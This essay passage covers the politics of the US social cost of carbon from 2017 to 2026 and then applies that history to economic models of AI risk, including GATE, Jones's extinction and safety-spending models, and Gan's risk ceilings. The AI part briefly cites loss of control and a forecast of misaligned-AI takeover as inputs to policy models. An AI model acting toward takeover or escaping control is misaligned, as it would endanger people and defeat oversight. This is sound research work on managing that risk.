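The carbon value fell in 2017 because the first Trump administration changed how it was calculated, not because of new climate research. The administration disbanded the group but kept its models, counted only domestic harm, and added a 7% discount rate alongside 3%. At 7%, $100 of damage a century from now is worth 12 cents today, and the carbon value fell to about $1. At 3%, most of the drop came from counting only domestic harm. Greenstone and colleagues had estimated the American share of the benefit from cutting emissions at 7 to 10% in FUND, or about 23% if every country loses the same share of its output, though they called the second figure highly speculative.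 They preferred a global value because a ton does harm everywhere and no country can solve the problem alone. Stern and colleagues note that the administration used the low values to justify replacing President Obama's Clean Power Plan with a rule that allowed coal plants to emit far more.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the largest revision in 2023. Following advice from the National Academies, it replaced the three old models with separate components for growth, climate, damage and discounting. It averaged three damage estimates, one of them from the model by Rennert and colleagues. It also lowered the discount rates, to 1.5, 2 and 2.5%. Because both sets of estimates include 2.5%, a rough comparison is possible:

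| Discount rate | Old models | EPA's 2023 models |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $51 | |
| 2.5% | $76 | $120 |
| 2% | | $190 |

The increases from $51 to $76 and from $120 to $190 come from discounting, and the increase from $76 to $120 comes mostly from new models and evidence. In proportional terms, discounting accounts for about two thirds of the total rise. The split is approximate because EPA's discount rates vary with economic growth, while the older rates were constant.

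The lower discount rate had a basis in market data and was not a purely political choice. Returns on safe bonds had fallen for decades, and EPA based its 2% rate on recent returns, much as the working group had based its 3% rate on older ones. Economists who think markets should set the discount rate therefore had a reason to accept the change.

*Climate Change, the Economy, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, a chapter of a July 2025 Department of Energy report, attributes the increase to new assumptions and argues that the results would hardly have differed under assumptions like the earlier ones. The 2.5% row casts doubt on that. The chapter also objects to EPA's reliance on a 2017 study of crop yields. Ross McKitrick, who co-wrote the report, found that half of the observations of carbon dioxide changes were missing from the study's data. When he restored as many as possible, the projected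 losses became gains. Farming makes up nearly half of the damage in Rennert and colleagues' model. If McKitrick is right, removing those losses would lower EPA's three-way average from $190 to roughly $160, and counting gains would lower it further. That correction would be substantial, but smaller than the effect of moving the discount rate by half a point.

### Back to no value

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Unleashing American Energy* (Federal Register, 2025). It abolished the working group, which President Biden had revived, and withdrew its estimates. Trump's stated reasons were that the calculation suffered from "logical deficiencies, a poor basis in empirical science, politicization" and had no foundation in legislation. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin added in an agency announcement that the previous administration had used the number to advance its climate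 agenda at great cost.

On 5 May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of regulatory review at the White House budget office, followed with detailed instructions. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then as little as the statute allows. Clark expected that agencies would rarely, if ever, need a dollar figure. He said that even agencies that must count tons should not price them, because the uncertainties "are too great" and the results would "simply mislead the American public". *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that the guidance ended the use of the $190 value.

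The highway safety agency had given much the same reason in 2006, and the appeals court had rejected it. Clark does not mention that case. He writes that he knows of no Supreme Court ruling requiring agencies to price emissions. He tells agencies that if an appeals court does require it, they should ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to apply a lower court's ruling beyond the case it decided.

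The most important test came in February 2026, when EPA repealed its endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding had required EPA to limit greenhouse gas emissions from new vehicles, and the repeal ended all of those limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that EPA expected the repeal to add 8.3 billion tons of greenhouse gases by 2055 but put no money value on the harm. EPA's analyses of the 2024 vehicle rules had included such a value. EPA also stopped valuing the health effects of soot and smog from vehicles, again citing uncertainty, although the evidence for those effects does not depend on climate models.

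EPA's cost-benefit analysis, which has the same title as the rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), contains four scenarios. They differ in the price of oil and in whether EPA counts the extra fuel that drivers will buy over a vehicle's whole life or only in the first two and a half years. Dividing each net benefit by the extra tons gives the carbon value at which the repeal would stop paying for itself:

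| Scenario | Net benefit without climate damage | Break-even carbon value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard oil price, all fuel | −$180 billion | Already a loss |
| Low oil price, all fuel | about $250 billion | $30 |
| Standard oil price, 2.5 years of fuel | about $790 billion | $95 |
| Low oil price, 2.5 years of fuel | $920 billion | $111 |

The division is crude because it treats a ton emitted in 2055 the same as one emitted in 2027. Still, the repeal passes a cost-benefit test in three of the four scenarios at $7 a ton, in two at $51, and in none at $190.

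The two most favorable scenarios depend on a doubtful step. EPA reasons that car buyers do not fully value future fuel savings. Tsai (2026), in *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*, replies that drivers pay for the fuel whether or not they considered it when buying the car. Joshua Linn, whose research EPA had cited for this step in its draft, told Chemnick (2025), in *Inside EPA’s analysis for killing the endangerment finding*, that his work supported counting seven years of fuel savings.

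EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) states that the agency did not rely on the cost-benefit analysis for the rule. The agency's legal argument is that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, and that the vehicle limits are futile because they would reduce warming by only about 0.019°C by 2100.

The social cost of carbon (SCC) puts a dollar value on even small changes in temperature. Under the DICE-2023 damage function, an extra 0.019°C on top of 3°C of warming costs about 0.04% of world output. If output is $120 trillion, slightly below its present level, that is nearly $50 billion a year. This estimate has all the weaknesses of the damage function, but it shows why a small change in temperature need not mean a small loss. Columbia Law School's *Responding to EPA's Claim* makes a similar point using EPA's 2023 SCC values, which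 imply that all US vehicle emissions cause about $415 billion of damage a year.

### Who used which argument

Opponents of carbon rules have long quoted Pindyck's verdict that the models are close to useless, but he went on to recommend a carbon tax. Clark lists some of the same uncertainties as Pindyck, such as the discount rate and the link between climate and the economy. But Clark names no academic critic, and he begins by doubting whether human emissions are changing the climate, a doubt Pindyck does not share.

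The Energy Department's report used the economics in the opposite way, to argue for modest action. Its economics chapter presents Nordhaus's results as the mainstream view and does not cite Pindyck. In Nordhaus's 2018 version of DICE, the best policy allowed 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and holding warming to 2.5°C left the world $43 trillion worse off than doing nothing. The department's *Climate* page summarizes the finding as a warning that aggressive cuts could do more harm than good.

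That version was out of date. In DICE-2023 the best policy holds warming to 2.6°C, close to the limit that the chapter describes as worse than inaction. The chapter acknowledges the newer model and attributes the change to its damage assumptions. At 3°C, Barrage and Nordhaus now assume a loss of 1.6% from ordinary damage, 1% from tipping points and 0.5% added by judgment for omissions. The chapter also trusts DICE on the best policy while dismissing the SCC as a set of "if-then" statements, which is hard to justify because both come from the same equations.

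Stern and colleagues complained in 2021 that some fossil fuel interests were using IAMs to argue for a weaker response. The 2025 report is more consistent with that pattern than with the idea that Pindyck's critique deprived the government of arguments for climate action.

In the end EPA used neither argument. Its draft repeal had drawn heavily on the Energy Department's report, but critics attacked the science, and a federal court found that the department had broken the law on advisory committees when it formed the group that wrote it. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that EPA said in a footnote to the final rule that it would not rely on the group or its report.

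There is no good evidence that the academic critics caused the withdrawal. The first Trump administration had already cut the value by more than 80% while using the models, so a government could get a low number without relying on Pindyck's criticism. Metcalf and Stock had hoped for a method that politicians could hardly influence, but the interagency process did not provide one.

### Pricing a target instead

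Stern and Stiglitz would extend their guardrail approach to carbon prices. A government would first decide how much warming or how many tons of emissions it will accept. Modellers would then use a detailed process model to find the carbon price that meets the target at the lowest cost, and officials would apply that price to every project and rule. In 2017 an international commission led by Stern and Stiglitz used this reasoning to recommend $40 to $80 a ton by 2020 and $50 to $100 by 2030, alongside other policies.

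Noah Kaufman and colleagues proposed a version for the United States in *Nature Climate Change* in 2020. They calculated only the carbon prices needed over the next decade or so to put the country on a path to net-zero emissions, because nobody can predict the cost of eliminating the last tons in 2050. For a 2050 target, they estimated $34 to $64 a ton in 2025 and $77 to $124 in 2030. The results depended most on oil prices and on how much other policies, such as efficiency standards, would achieve.

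In 2009 Britain replaced the SCC with a carbon value based on its emissions targets. The government more than tripled that value for most uses in 2021, after Parliament had changed its 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. The central value for 2020 is now £241 a ton, or roughly $310, with a range of 50% either way.

Joseph Aldy, Matthew Kotchen, Robert Stavins and James Stock objected in *Science* in 2021 that a target hides how costs and benefits were weighed. Somebody has to decide that net zero by 2050 is worth its cost and that neither 2040 nor 2060 would be better, but the resulting price doesn't show the reasons. Britain's revision illustrates the problem, since it tripled the value of a ton of emissions without any new estimate of the harm a ton does.

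Stern and colleagues answer that governments did weigh the costs, and that they tightened their targets after the IPCC reported in 2018 that 2°C of warming was much more dangerous than 1.5°C, and after clean technology had become cheaper. That fairly describes how the targets came about, but outsiders still can't check the governments' judgment. Aldy and colleagues are right about this, although a social cost of carbon also contains hidden judgments, in the damage function and the discount rate.

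Tying the American social cost of carbon (SCC) to an emissions target would not have protected it either. Britain's target is set in an act of Parliament, but the United States has no comparable law, and the president who abolished the SCC also ordered the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

### What an official can do with each

Suppose a proposed rule would cut emissions at a cost of $100 a ton. An official using a social cost of carbon of $190 should accept the rule, but one using $51 should reject it because the harm avoided is worth less than the cost. An official using a target-based price of $64 should also reject it, because the country can and should make cheaper cuts elsewhere.

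A target-based price is therefore the better tool for a government that has decided how far to cut emissions and needs to choose how. It depends on the cost of technology over the next ten years, which people can check as they go, rather than on the damage from 4°C of warming. It doesn't help a government that is still deciding on the target or considering whether to drop it. Those decisions require an estimate of harm, and the American record suggests that officials should distrust any single figure. A range calculated at several discount rates, with domestic and global harm shown separately, would have shown that most of the changes since 2010 were policy choices.

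Officials who trust none of the estimates can use a break-even calculation. Circular A-4, the budget office's 2003 guide to cost-benefit analysis, recommends one when an agency cannot put a value on an important effect, and Trump's 2025 order required agencies to follow that guide until they received new instructions. To justify the vehicle repeal this way, EPA would have had to defend the view that a ton of carbon dioxide does less than $30 of harm, or less than $111 on its most favorable assumptions. On EPA's standard assumptions, the repeal's costs exceeded its benefits even if the harm was zero.

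## What the dispute implies for formal models of AI risk

Economists have started to add artificial intelligence (AI) to models of economic growth, much as DICE adds the climate to one. Some of these models leave out catastrophe, while others are designed mainly to study it. Pindyck, Stern and the defenders of IAMs were writing about the climate, and only some of their arguments apply to AI.

### From computing power to growth

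The closest counterpart to DICE is *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Its subtitle describes it as an integrated assessment model. GATE has three parts. In the first, spending on chips, data centers and research builds up "effective compute", the amount of calculation available to AI after allowing for better algorithms. The second converts effective compute into the share of human tasks that AI can perform. The third combines AI, human labor and physical capital to produce output, some of which pays for more AI.

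The second part does the job that the damage function does in DICE, since it links a technical quantity to an economic one. Between a starting level of compute, C₀, and the level at which AI can do everything, C₁, the equation is:

share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks already automated. If C₁ is 10,000 times C₀, each tenfold increase in compute automates another quarter of the remaining tasks.

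In the third part, tasks depend on one another, so the ones that still need people limit how much automating the others can raise output. Suppose, as a limiting case, that AI performs a share f of all tasks in unlimited quantity, the workers it replaces do not move to other tasks, and the capital stock stays the same. With Epoch's default values, output is then 1 / (1 − f) times what it was. Automating half of all tasks doubles output, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten.

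As in DICE, an imaginary planner with perfect foresight chooses consumption and investment to maximize discounted welfare.

### What GATE leaves out

Epoch's GATE model contains no catastrophe. The planner's welfare depends only on consumption, with no allowance for the chance that people do not survive. Users can switch on uncertainty, but only about how many tasks AI will be able to do, and in the model's actual outcome AI always becomes able to do them all. Epoch's long discussion of limitations covers scarce data, labor markets and competition between companies, but not accidents, misuse or loss of control. The closest thing to physical harm is waste heat, which limits how much computing the planet can support but does not harm people in the model.

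This omission affects any policy a user tests. Epoch AI suggests simulating regulation by capping large training runs. In GATE, a binding cap can only delay automation and lower welfare, because nothing in the model becomes safer. That result would follow from the omission, though it would look like a finding about regulation. American fuel-economy rules once looked less worthwhile for a similar reason, because the agency setting them had put no value on cutting carbon emissions.

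Adding a fixed yearly chance of extinction to a model would do little to help a planner decide how fast to develop AI. It has the same mathematical effect as a higher rate of pure time preference, which is how Stern used it when he set δ at 0.1%. The planner would care less about the future, but building AI would not raise the risk. To be useful for this decision, the model has to make the risk depend on what the planner builds.

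### The projections and the reviews

The default run of the GATE model put AI investment in 2025 far too high. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that it set the best level of investment for that year at $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Epoch estimates that major AI companies spent about $200 billion in 2024, and OpenAI's Stargate project, among the largest then planned, was a $500 billion commitment.

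In the default run, the world economy also grows by 23% in 2027. World output grew by roughly 3% in 2025, as in most recent years, and would take seven years to grow 23% at that pace. Potlogea and Ho consider the projection extremely unlikely. They tried to make the model's results less extreme by assuming that the planner undervalues research, that investors doubt how far automation can go, and that displaced workers never change jobs. With the first two changes, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three, growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. They could not explain the large gap between investment in the model and actual investment.

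The miss is less damaging to GATE than it looks, because the 2027 growth rate depends on 2025 spending that never took place. It therefore cannot test whether automation raises growth as much as GATE implies. The miss does count against using a planner with perfect foresight to describe what companies will do. Epoch AI tells users that the results are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's forecasts, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

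Outside economists could point to the equations in GATE that they disbelieved. In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand and call the automation curve arbitrary. They also object that GATE uses a single number for how easily any task can replace any other, so a user has to estimate, for example, how easily hedge trimming can replace bus driving. Benzell wonders where the starting share of automated tasks comes from. Epoch explains that it chose the share that makes the model's spending on computing match the real figure. Even so, Benzell began reading about 90% confident that a model of this kind would help people plan for different scenarios.

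The economist Ben Golub was more favorable in a review that Epoch AI published. He thought the treatment of hardware and software would become a benchmark, and he valued having the equations written down as "a starting point to argue about". But he noticed that the model leaves out the harms of AI research, which can lead to loss of control over weapons, to biological hazards and to political instability. Because the companies doing the research do not bear these harms, Golub doubted that the world invests too little in AI and suggested that slower development might be better for society. Potlogea and Ho read their results as some evidence of underinvestment, but they concede in a parenthesis that such harms have to be weighed against it.

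### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, started from the harm. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should use an AI that makes them rich but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, using it for t years multiplies consumption by e^(gt), while the chance of survival falls to e^(−pt). Here g is the growth rate and p is the yearly risk of extinction. Expected welfare is proportional to:

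e^(−pt) × u(c₀e^(gt))

The function u gives the welfare from a level of consumption, and c₀ is consumption today. Another year of AI adds g to consumption but costs a chance p of losing everything. People should therefore continue until:

v = g / p

v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, because US agencies' usual figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000.

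If AI brings growth of 10% a year with a yearly extinction risk of 1%, then g / p is 10, and people should go on using AI until they are rich enough for v to rise from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If η is 1, v rises one-for-one with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

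With η at 2, welfare has an upper limit that no amount of wealth can exceed. The value of life then rises much faster as people get richer, and 4.5 years are enough. The rows for 1% and 2% in the table come from Jones, and the other two follow from the same formulas:

| Yearly risk | Best policy if η is 1 | Total risk | Best policy if η is 2 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years of AI | 50% | 11 years of AI | 5% |
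| 1% | 40 years | 33% | 4.5 years | 4% |
| 1.5% | 7 years | 10% | 11 months | 1% |
| 2% | Stop at once | 0% | Stop at once | 0% |

If η is 1, the yearly risk in the first column decides almost everything. People should stop AI at once if that risk is above g / 6, or 1.67%, but accept a total risk of about 50% if it is 0.5%. Jones calls the two risk values he uses "completely made up". The more robust finding is that with η at 2, the total risk worth taking is small in every row. GATE's default η of 1.45 falls in between, giving about nine years of AI and a total risk of 8% at a yearly risk of 1%.

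Jones found an important exception when AI also helps people live longer. The benefit is then measured in years of life, like the cost, and does not fade as people get richer. Someone with 40 years left who would gain another ten could accept a 20% chance of immediate death and break even on their own expected years of life. This calculation leaves out people not yet born, for whom extinction is purely a loss.

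In *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, Tom Houlden extends the model so that people can pause AI while they work on safety, and the economy can grow without AI. Both changes are realistic, and he finds that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

### How much to spend on safety

A second model takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that extinction either happens or does not at the end of a single period of about ten years. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies:

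s / (1 − s) = effect of spending × risk × value of life

The effect of spending is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is about 180 years of consumption, from the $10 million that US agencies commonly use and yearly consumption of $56,000. With deliberately cautious figures, the right-hand side is:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Even cautious inputs justify spending nearly 2% of income. The full model justifies much more because it assumes safety work is more effective. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, counting only the lives of people already alive. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more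 spending against catastrophe without appealing to the distant future.

The table shows what happens when one input changes:

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
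| Future people count as much as one more present population | 29.5% |

Optimal spending is lower both when safety work is weak, because the money reduces risk very little, and when it is very strong, because a smaller sum is enough. Solving Jones's equation for zero spending shows that the optimal amount is zero once the risk is below about 0.24%. The result therefore depends most on the size of the risk and the effectiveness of safety work, and nobody has measured either.

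Jones tried to address this by running the model ten million times with random inputs. Average spending was 8.1% of GDP, and a third of the runs had no spending. When he raised the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Pindyck's objection to Monte Carlo simulation fully applies here, because the average mostly reflects the range the modeller chose. But the case for spending at least 1% of GDP holds for many combinations of inputs, including about two thirds of those in the first set of runs.

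### Danger that grows, and danger that research can reduce

Later models make the risk depend on more than the calendar. In one of the scenarios in Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the danger of extinction rises as consumption rises. Extinction is then certain in the end, and the expected time until it happens is:

√(π / (2εg))

ε measures how strongly consumption raises the danger. Because g is under the square root, growth that is four times as fast halves the time that humanity can expect to survive. Growiec and Prettner find, as Jones did, that when η is above 1, society should accept very little risk however fast AI makes the economy grow.

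Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, moves the problem inside an AI company. The company divides its growing supply of chips among paying customers, research on stronger systems and research on safety. The monthly danger of a catastrophe is:

danger = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

h is the danger of having a system of a given ability in use for a month, k is the danger of each advance to a stronger one, and S is the stock of knowledge about safety. Going slower spreads the same advances over more months. It does nothing about k and prolongs exposure to h, so delay reduces the danger only if the company uses the time to increase S.

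Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year, since a rival might catch up. The inputs, which Gan describes as judgments, come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Without safety research, the danger from the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. Even with every chip used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months in all. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

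Under one policy that comes close to this limit, the company spends a year on safety alone, then follows its original schedule. By then, the schedule needs only an eighth of the company's chips because the supply has quadrupled. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, an 8% chance of catastrophe remains, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

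Gan reports that these limits stay the same when the starting probability is much lower than 75%, but that is because the ceiling falls in proportion. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. If the probability were 5% and the ceiling stayed where it is, the same formulas would require only about three months of research instead of 17. The assumed probability therefore still matters a great deal to a regulator with a fixed idea of how much danger is tolerable.

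Gan also describes other work from 2026. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with progress. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a speed limit that adapts to new information gives the best worst-case protection.

### Which objections carry over

Pindyck's main complaint fits Jones's models better than it fits DICE. A modeller who enters 1% for the risk of extinction has assumed the most important part of the answer, and running the model cannot show whether 1% was a good guess. Jones acknowledges this and uses the first model to show which inputs matter, which is close to the teaching role that Pindyck allows.

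Pindyck would ask experts directly, and people already judge AI risk in roughly this way. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose estimates of existential risk averaged more than 10%. Gan cites a forecasting group, Samotsvety, that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. The AI Futures Project wants outside assessors to estimate each company's risk and the government to cap it. Such judgments can reflect evidence that can't be put into an equation, but they can't determine how much delay or spending a given level of risk would justify, the question Jones and Gan address.

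Pindyck's point about discounting applies much less to models of AI risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the discount rate cancels out because it scales the gains and losses equally. In the spending model, the danger is only ten years away, so raising the discount rate for those years from 1% to 5% lowers optimal spending from 15.8% to about 11% of GDP. The same change in DICE-2023 cuts the SCC by more than 90%.

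Stern's objection that growth continues whatever happens also applies to GATE. Growth in GATE comes from investment, which is an improvement on DICE, but nothing that AI does can interrupt it. Fast growth would also make any gradual harm added to the model count for little. With growth of 20% a year and Epoch's default settings, $100 of harm ten years from now counts for about $4 today. Part of this discount comes from a 5% rate of pure time preference, which Epoch took from the rates governments use to discount money. Those rates already account for growth, so GATE accounts for it twice.

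A richer person minds losing $100 less but has more to lose by dying. In Jones's model, the value of life therefore rises with income, and people should become more careful about extinction as they get richer. A damage function would miss this because it would treat extinction as a percentage loss of output.

Like the climate-economy models Stern criticizes, Jones's models leave out some kinds of damage. In them, either everyone dies or growth continues undisturbed. They omit outcomes between these two, such as a war, a lasting dictatorship, a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, or the political instability that Golub mentions. Stern's proposals for modeling damage that persists from one year to the next would be a reasonable place to start adding them.

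The defenders argue that people can dispute an explicit assumption but not an unstated one, and that argument looks strong here. Golub and Benzell could object to particular parts of GATE within weeks of reading it, and readers can easily calculate the level of risk at which Jones's answer reverses. The argument is weaker where a model omits something altogether. GATE's equations are all public, but none of them concerns survival, and readers have to notice that for themselves.

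### Where the comparison fails

A model of AI risk has less established science to build on than DICE does. In a climate-economy model, the half that links emissions to warming rests on tested physics. Scientists know how much heat a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, and they can check a simple model against much more detailed ones. AI researchers have measured how performance improves with computing power, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result. But no law connects computing power to the share of jobs that AI can do, still less to the chance that people lose control of it.

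Some forecasts from AI models like GATE can be checked much sooner than forecasts of climate damage. Epoch published GATE in March 2025, and by the end of that year AI investment had not reached the model's figure of $25 trillion. Economists will wait most of a century to learn what 4°C of warming costs. Frequent checks of spending, growth and automation should allow modellers to correct those parts of an AI model quickly.

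A decade without a disaster would reveal little about the risk of extinction from AI. The chance of such a decade is about 90% if the true risk is 1% a year and 99% if it is 0.1%. Yet in Jones's spending model, a tenfold difference in the ten-year risk is enough to change the recommendation from no program to a large one. Researchers would have to learn from near misses and tests of AI systems, and there is no agreed method for turning such evidence into a probability.

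### Rules for building such models

Some rules for modellers come directly from work on climate or AI, while others are untested inferences from the record described here.

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Say which inputs are measurements and which are judgments | Gan does this |
| Present results as conditional on the assumptions | Epoch AI's advice to users of GATE |
| Vary a few important inputs one at a time | Pindyck's advice on climate models |
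| Look for policies that work across the whole range of an unknown input | Gan, and robust decision making in climate economics |
| Make the danger depend on what developers build and on safety work | Inference from GATE's omission; Gan does this |
| Include lasting harm short of extinction | Inference from Stern's critique |
| Report the level of risk at which the decision changes | Inference from Jones's results |
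| Publish forecasts for the next year or two and score them | Inference from GATE's first projections |

Modelers would probably help officials most by reporting the level of risk at which a decision changes, because officials could use that threshold without a full estimate of the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, they would only need to know whether the yearly risk is above or below 1.67%. If the experts they consult cannot agree even on that, officials cannot use the model to decide whether to stop, and they would learn no more from ten million random runs than from a single line of arithmetic.
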